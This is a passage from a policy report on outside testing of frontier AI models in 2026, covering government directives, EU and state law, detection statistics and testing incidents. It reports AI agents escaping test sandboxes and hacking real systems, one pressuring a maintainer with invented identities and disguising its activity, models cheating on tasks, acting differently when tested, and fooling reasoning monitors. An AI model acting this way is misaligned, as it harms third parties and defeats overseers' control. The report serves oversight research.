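The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help build a biological weapon, or that resisted its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer that declines to take part can still be given the label. The label has no direct legal effect on a developer that stays out, but it may have indirect ones. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect that such a company could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

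Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But agencies keep all their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

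The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

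Some testing therefore lay behind the order, but one company's report of one technique triggered it, and the earlier government testing seems to have had little influence. The remedy also suited the law better than the danger, since export controls restrict only foreigners and a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. The models went offline for everyone because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

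The controls lasted 18 days and led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown caused a lot of disruption for a small improvement in safety.

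Legal power gained the government more cooperation from Anthropic. The company promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's access agreement with the government was still formally voluntary, but the company now knew that a breakdown in relations might bring the restrictions back.

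OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's had ended. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI, which had been previewing the model to officials for a month, complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

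Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No law required OpenAI to agree, but refusing would have been risky because the request came from a government that had forced a competitor's models off the market 13 days earlier.

CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. The general launch followed on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given the launch a green light, but a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The week before, though, Lutnick had said that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. The preview delayed access for most customers by about two weeks and gave CAISI time to test the model, but no published result shows whether the testers found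 anything that OpenAI then fixed.

The administration finished the framework for future reviews around its deadline of 1 August and discussed it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that only participants would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in a post on X.

 

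*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), which relayed the post, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the August meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Semafor, that the White House had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that the largest laboratories know the rules while everyone else has to guess.

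Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published benchmark. The order classifies the benchmark but not the terms on which developers hand over models or the way the government picks trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that NIST publish criteria for those partners, since outsiders can't tell who is eligible. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that classified criteria also don't go through the public comment that is usual for federal standards.

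### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks from those models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. A developer that does not follow the Code must comply in another way.

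The duty to use outside testers appears in the Code. Signatories carry out light tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before they put it on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, qualified independent evaluators must also assess the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

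Selected evaluators should receive deep access, including the model's written reasoning, measurements of its internal workings, and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the developer still chooses the evaluator. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one could also matter a lot, because so few organisations can do the work.

The European Commission gained its own powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

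The European Commission had already published detailed rules for examinations in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may request model weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep test questions secret. METR got employee-like access because Anthropic offered it, whereas the Commission could order an unwilling developer to provide it.

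The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer during at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. An organisation like METR, which uses developers' models free of charge, would have to declare its interests but could still be eligible. The developer may object to an expert but cannot choose one.

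The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The American export directive was not based on any public finding.

The European Commission plans to start with technical talks with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Staffing may be another reason for restraint. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Their statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, presents UK AISI as the model for recruiting experts, although the British institute has no regulation to enforce. More recently, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does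 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report's assessment that projected staff and budgets looked inadequate for enforcement.

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of its legal powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three cases of its own, according to Forlini.

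These incidents happened during testing, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to them because it exempts research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers have a gap much like the one in China's filing system, which does not cover models used only inside a company.

### California and New York

Neither state requires a frontier developer to let in an outside tester. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that none were. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits starting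 in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

The law covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the office has no power to examine the models.

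New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the final version closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The bill that the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the closest either state came to a power to block a release.

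The fines are small for companies of this size. In California, the maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. The laws therefore work mainly through publicity, with a penalty for false or missing statements. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813 will create a list of approved auditors, but using them will be voluntary.

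### Britain's postponed bill

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but by December the government had not introduced one. Business Quarter reported that month that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement that includes independent checks on AI.

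UK AISI currently tests models with developers' consent. Its work is the best evidence that a government can build a capable testing body without a legal mandate, since its staff found flaws that developers fixed or at least disclosed. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer refused, because the leading American companies have so far had reasons to cooperate.

### Whether a mandate is worth its costs

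Legal power would help most with developers that never invite outside testers. None of METR's 15 reports covers a closed model whose developer did not take part, and a Commission order could make such a report possible. A mandate would also protect the tester, because a company could no longer punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing access.

Even so, legal power does not replace cooperation. A model's abilities can be hard to draw out without help from the engineers who built it, which is presumably why OpenAI sent its experts to Washington. A hostile developer could hand over everything the order lists and volunteer nothing else. The EU rules forbid technical obstacles that materially impede an evaluation, but an investigator may not notice that the developer has left out a helpful detail.

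In June, while complying with the export directive, Anthropic repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Large companies may favor rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. But Anthropic was asking for a power that would apply to its own products, at a time when it was losing money because such a power lacked clear limits.

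Critics fear that a mandate fixes tests in place while models change. The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations covered a handful of models when the Act passed. The Code's drafters wrote its safety chapter with 5 to 15 developers in mind, and warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. A good test can also become unreliable quickly. METR's time-horizon measure gave no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a law that named this measure would have required a number that METR itself distrusted.

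Drafters can reduce this problem by putting the duty to test in the law and the methods in a document that officials can update. The Code takes roughly this approach and calls for developers to keep to the state of the art. It also recommends a review about every two years, which is slow for this field. The American benchmark can change faster because no public procedure governs it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has improved.

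Political use of legal power is a more serious danger. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June directive as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the directive by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about hacking and not only about Anthropic.

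Nobody outside can settle the question, because the government gave no detailed reasons. This is a reason to write a better law more than a reason to have none. The officials who acted against Anthropic had no testing mandate and did not need one. A statute that required a written finding and allowed an appeal would have made a political motive harder to hide, but it would not have ruled one out, and a ruling party that controls the courts can ignore such limits. A government can also write political demands into the test itself, as China does in its filing tests, so that a company cannot accept only the safety checks.

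The effect on what gets tested and reported is the hardest to measure. If a bad result can stop a release, a developer has a reason to run fewer tests, describe the results vaguely, or keep a powerful model for internal use. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also hesitate to report it after seeing what followed Amazon's report. Voluntary schemes carry some of the same risk. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later demand the data companies share with the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.

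The evidence so far is mixed. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and opened a programme for researchers to submit them, so officials may now receive more information. But Anthropic did this under a threat to restore the controls, and the public cannot see what any company has decided not to test or write down.

A power to obtain access creates less of this pressure than a power to block, because access alone does not stop a launch. It also gives politicians less to misuse. Blocking a release requires agreement on how much danger is too much, and in June there was none for jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a standard that would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how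 easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same work.

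## Whether the tests would catch dangerous behaviour

A law can give a tester access to a model, and secure funding can let the tester report freely, but neither helps if the tests miss the danger. In 2025 and 2026, many dangerous behaviours got past the tests. Several of them left traces that a tester with the right access, or a reason to look, could have found earlier, so the choice of institution can matter even before testing improves.

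### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of trials, and a tester runs *n* trials that do not affect one another. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If a model misbehaves on average once in 10,000 answers, a tester who asks 2,000 questions has about an 18% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 questions.

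| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 trials | In 2,000 trials | In 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 18% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% | 26% |

By the same formula, if *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 2,000 answers without a failure, the model might still fail about once in 670. A service that answered a million similar questions a day could fail about 1,500 times a day.

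A Chinese company that tested its model on all 2,000 questions in a bank of the minimum size before filing would have only an 18% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. With the minimum sample of 1,000 questions, the chance would be about 10%.

The pass mark matters more than the sample size, because a model passes with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 questions is enough to measure average quality, since a model that answered 12% of the questions badly would fail about 97 times in 100. But the average covers 31 risks, and an answer that insults the elderly counts the same as one that promotes terrorism. If a company wrote the minimum of 50 questions on one of the political risks, about 25 would reach the sample. The model could answer all 25 badly, do the same on two more such risks, and still pass.

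The standard is partly defensible. In CSET's translation, a test question bank is a set of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", so a model that fails 10% of them should fail much less often with ordinary users. A company can also run far more questions than the minimum, since software can judge the answers with little human labour. But a 90% pass mark suits only harms that a society can tolerate in small numbers. For help with a biological weapon, one confirmed failure should be enough to hold back a model.

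Large samples are much harder to get when the test is a long task instead of a question. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run took between 10 and 34 hours of work. Thirty thousand ten-hour runs would take one copy of the model 34 years. A developer can run many copies at once but has to pay for all of them, so testers of agents usually work with dozens of runs and learn little about rare behaviour.

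All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models can underperform or act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic saw a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, according to Upstox, an Indian trading platform that publishes news.

### Rare situations and common failures

A behaviour that looks rare overall may be common in an unusual situation, so running more trials is not always the best way to find it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real companies' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who picked 2,000 of the runs at random would have had an 8% chance of including at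 least one of the six.

Anthropic (2026) later built a simulation of the circumstances. In a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two trials would have had a 96% chance of showing this at least once. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and nine trials would have the same chance of showing it. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results carry over to the real world, but that uncertainty is not enough to erase the difference between one in 23,500 and four in five.

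Anthropic acknowledged that, before release, it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The test was missing because its testers had not thought of the situation, not because their sample was too small. It therefore matters which institution does the testing, because different testers will think of different situations.

### Coverage

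Coverage is the range of dangers a tester looks for. China's filing standard does not list hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, so a company could ask its model 30,000 questions instead of 2,000 and still learn nothing about those dangers.

The better-known Western testers have gaps too. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without its permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, AI agents from February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The assessment did not cover indirect undermining, in which AI weakens human control without escaping from it.

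UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how a company's internal models might act when they help with safety work. Sabotaged research could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A test before public launch, like China's, would not examine a model in this role.

No tester has a wide enough view alone. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for classified subjects, which leaves those to governments. Developers have records of what millions of people do with their models. Independent auditors can work on dangers that nobody has asked about, as METR did with rogue deployment. Auditors are the best placed of the three to fill gaps, because developers and governments both have subjects they would prefer to leave alone. But auditors can do this only if donors or a public fund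 pay them to choose their own tests.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model may get a low score. UK AISI therefore tests hacking under what its *Incident Report* (2026) calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with the developers' filters turned off and, until August 2026, with open internet access.

The developer's engineers are best placed to do this because they know which tools and settings suit their model, but they work for the company that a high score would hurt. An outsider has less reason to stop early but usually has less time and knowledge. In the most promising arrangement, the developer's engineers help set up the test, and the outsider runs it and writes up the result. OpenAI did part of this when it kept experts in Washington during CAISI's testing of GPT-5.6.

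Faults in a test can make scores too high or too low. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing a test's design can show that it is too easy or too hard, but cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs it. Cheating raises scores. In METR's May assessment, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, so a tester who counted successes without reading the transcripts would have overstated what the agents could do without cheating. In some of UK AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. This lowers scores, and UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks also push models towards breaking rules.

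Better elicitation makes testing more dangerous as well as more accurate. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents of July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it asked testers to adopt before these tests resumed:

- The test runs in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and the tester checks the seal beforehand.
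- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt gives limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

These are sensible precautions, and UK AISI is making similar changes. But a tester who orders the model to stay off the internet learns only whether it obeys a clear order, and people at work often leave such limits unstated. The most alarming behaviour that UK AISI recorded in 2026 came to light because the internet was open and nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured task of this kind to its pre-release testing, which keeps some of the ambiguity. The testers are also less independent, because the company whose model they are testing now sets conditions for them.

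### Access to unsafeguarded models and internal records

Government institutes are the natural place to test models without safeguards, but the UK AISI incident shows that they can also lose control of such a model. They need someone monitoring the test runs as well as secure premises.

Internal records pose a different problem, because only the developer can search all of them. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling records METR had requested. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, Claude reviewed them, and the search found nothing else as serious.

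METR's access had changed a good deal in a year. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, including a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the report's argument, but had little means of checking the answers. Its agreement on the 2026 incidents runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

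Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so testing depends on automated monitors. In METR's May assessment, monitors caught more than 80% of misconduct in artificial scenarios. Misses are not random, so a monitor that misses 20% of incidents could miss three separate incidents more often than the 0.8% of the time expected by chance. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitors to classify the situation as a simulation. A model that reasons the same way every time could fool the same monitor every time. An outside auditor therefore adds more by using a different monitor than by rerunning the company's own.

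Even a perfect test of a model would miss failures in how the company runs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, a gap in the systems through which Anthropic's contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these systems, and the company later raised its rating of the risk its models had posed at that time from very low to low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought. An outside tip in April had already led it to a second failure on the same platforms.

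Testers also need up-to-date access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A resident auditor or a regulator with a continuing right to request information can tell when that happens, but a tester invited only once cannot.

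### What outsiders caught

In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was a clear success for a government tester without legal powers, though the flaws concerned conventional security more than the model's own conduct.

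That May, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. The advice came early enough to matter, which supports Apollo's argument for testing before the final version exists.

UK AISI's discovery in July 2026 was more serious. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. In ten runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no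 evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Because the runs affected one another, which the formula does not allow for, 21% may overstate how often the model would start such behaviour by itself.

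UK AISI's experiment is good evidence against Mythos 5 but almost no evidence that the other models stay within their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in one of 35 runs. If that were its true rate, a series of 35 runs would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time. The remaining five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them, but that is still consistent with a rate of about 7%, more than twice what the testers saw in GPT-5.6 Sol.

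In the British incident, agents cooperated, and when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, one of them edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Claude had not tried to coordinate with other agents or hide its actions in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated itself. Anthropic's testing before release had not warned of misconduct this severe.

UK AISI deserves only part of the credit, however. It had designed the exercise to measure hacking ability, and the misconduct was a surprise. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live, and the institute noticed it only on 28 July through general security monitoring. It conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. By then, Mythos 5 had been available to selected organisations for more than six weeks. The institute contained the incident within about an hour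 of discovering it and published an account of its mistakes a week later.

Outsiders with no official role can also find weaknesses, as Amazon's researchers did with the technique that led to the June export restrictions. Earlier testers had found no universal jailbreak, but that did not rule out a method that bypassed only some of the safeguards.

### What outsiders missed

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites and systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

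1. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
3. It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
4. It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Fortune reported that month that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

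Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. The cases still matter for judging outside testers because the model was not attacking anything. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, stresses that the detailed cases came from ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but added that people give models vague tasks every day. Outside tests concentrate on hacking, biology and loss of control, so they would have had little chance of catching a false police tip.

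Outsiders also lacked the records, because the actions happened in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, which CAISI and UK AISI do not monitor. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in the same month, too late for METR to have found the cases first. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger, but also a setting in which such behaviour appears.

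Anthropic's earlier hacking incidents are a worse failure for outside testing, because an outside tester had built the exercises. All four happened in evaluations from the same partner, Irregular, which told Claude it had no internet access but left the connection open by mistake. Neither company noticed at the time. Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a statement from Irregular welcoming Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency".

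The January incident also weakens METR's conclusion in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. An early version of the model had broken into real systems during a hacking exercise, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's conclusion may still be right, since such a break-in is far from a catastrophe. But METR reached it without knowing about the most relevant incident on record, which more skilled testing would not have revealed.

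Outsiders did somewhat better with OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's agent had left its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently looking for the answers to its test. METR had reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating a month earlier, but it could not have predicted from that that a model would attack another company.

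Developers can also misread what they find. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that reading. It now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the models had been reckless. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. To its credit, Anthropic corrected itself before METR had begun to report, but readers of the July account had no independent analysis to compare with it.

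The record is skewed as a basis for comparing institutions. It includes only failures that someone noticed and published, so a developer that searched no transcripts would have fewer on record, and Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes so much. Counting who found each fault also understates what outsiders contribute, because outside pressure led to several of Anthropic's own findings. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July review, and the preparations for METR exposed the fourth incident.

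### Chinese developers as their own testers

In China, the most detailed public evidence of dangerous abilities now comes from the companies. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported what the developer MiniMax found while training and evaluating M4, its new flagship model with 2.7 trillion parameters. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, and it found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

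MiniMax has restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions. Announcing such abilities also advertises the model, as it did for Anthropic with Mythos Preview. But MiniMax's account of an attack on its own systems is more believable than the rest, because it could embarrass the company.

DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks at about the same time. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, all of which are missing from the filing standard that DeepSeek helped to draft. The policy also sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also reportedly announced new limits to curb misuse.

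The policy is an advance for DeepSeek, which had stayed out of the industry's renewed safety commitments in 2025. Ma does not say who will check that the company follows it. An academic Ma interviewed described the new rules as "self-initiated", and Ma credits no ministry institute or independent auditor with any of the findings on M4. State bodies may have run tests that they did not publish, and CAICT's ratings of coding models show that it can test for serious misuse. But on the public evidence, Chinese companies do most of the testing for the most serious dangers themselves, and MiniMax decided what to look for in M4 and how much of what it found to announce.

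## Whether different testers agree about the same model

MiniMax's account of M4 would be more convincing if a second tester had examined the model and found the same. If testers with different loyalties agree, readers can trust the result without relying on any one institution. Many other Chinese models have more than one tester because their weights are public.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

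In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in programming and hacking.

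The difference in security was much larger. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

The announcement left the tests open to the charge that they served American policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Under the president's AI Action Plan, CAISI also tracked DeepSeek's downloads, which measure market share, not safety.

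CAISI has since published findings that fit less well with the charge that it only wants to discredit Chinese AI. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model may be harder to hijack and jailbreak than other Chinese open models. CAISI's choice of subjects still favours the United States, because these reports include American models only for comparison.

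### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI sums up a model's ability as a time lag, using a method from school examinations. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

*1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, giving GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on a given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

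DeepSeek's own results show V4 Pro matching models only two months old. The six-month difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a public set of hard science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. A developer can train on public questions, even by accident, and can choose which results to report. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Its estimate is therefore more believable, though outsiders cannot repeat its private tests.

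UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and METR's tests allow a comparison:

| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | American model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
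| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| METR | R1-0528 | Software tasks | Models of late 2024 | About 6 months |

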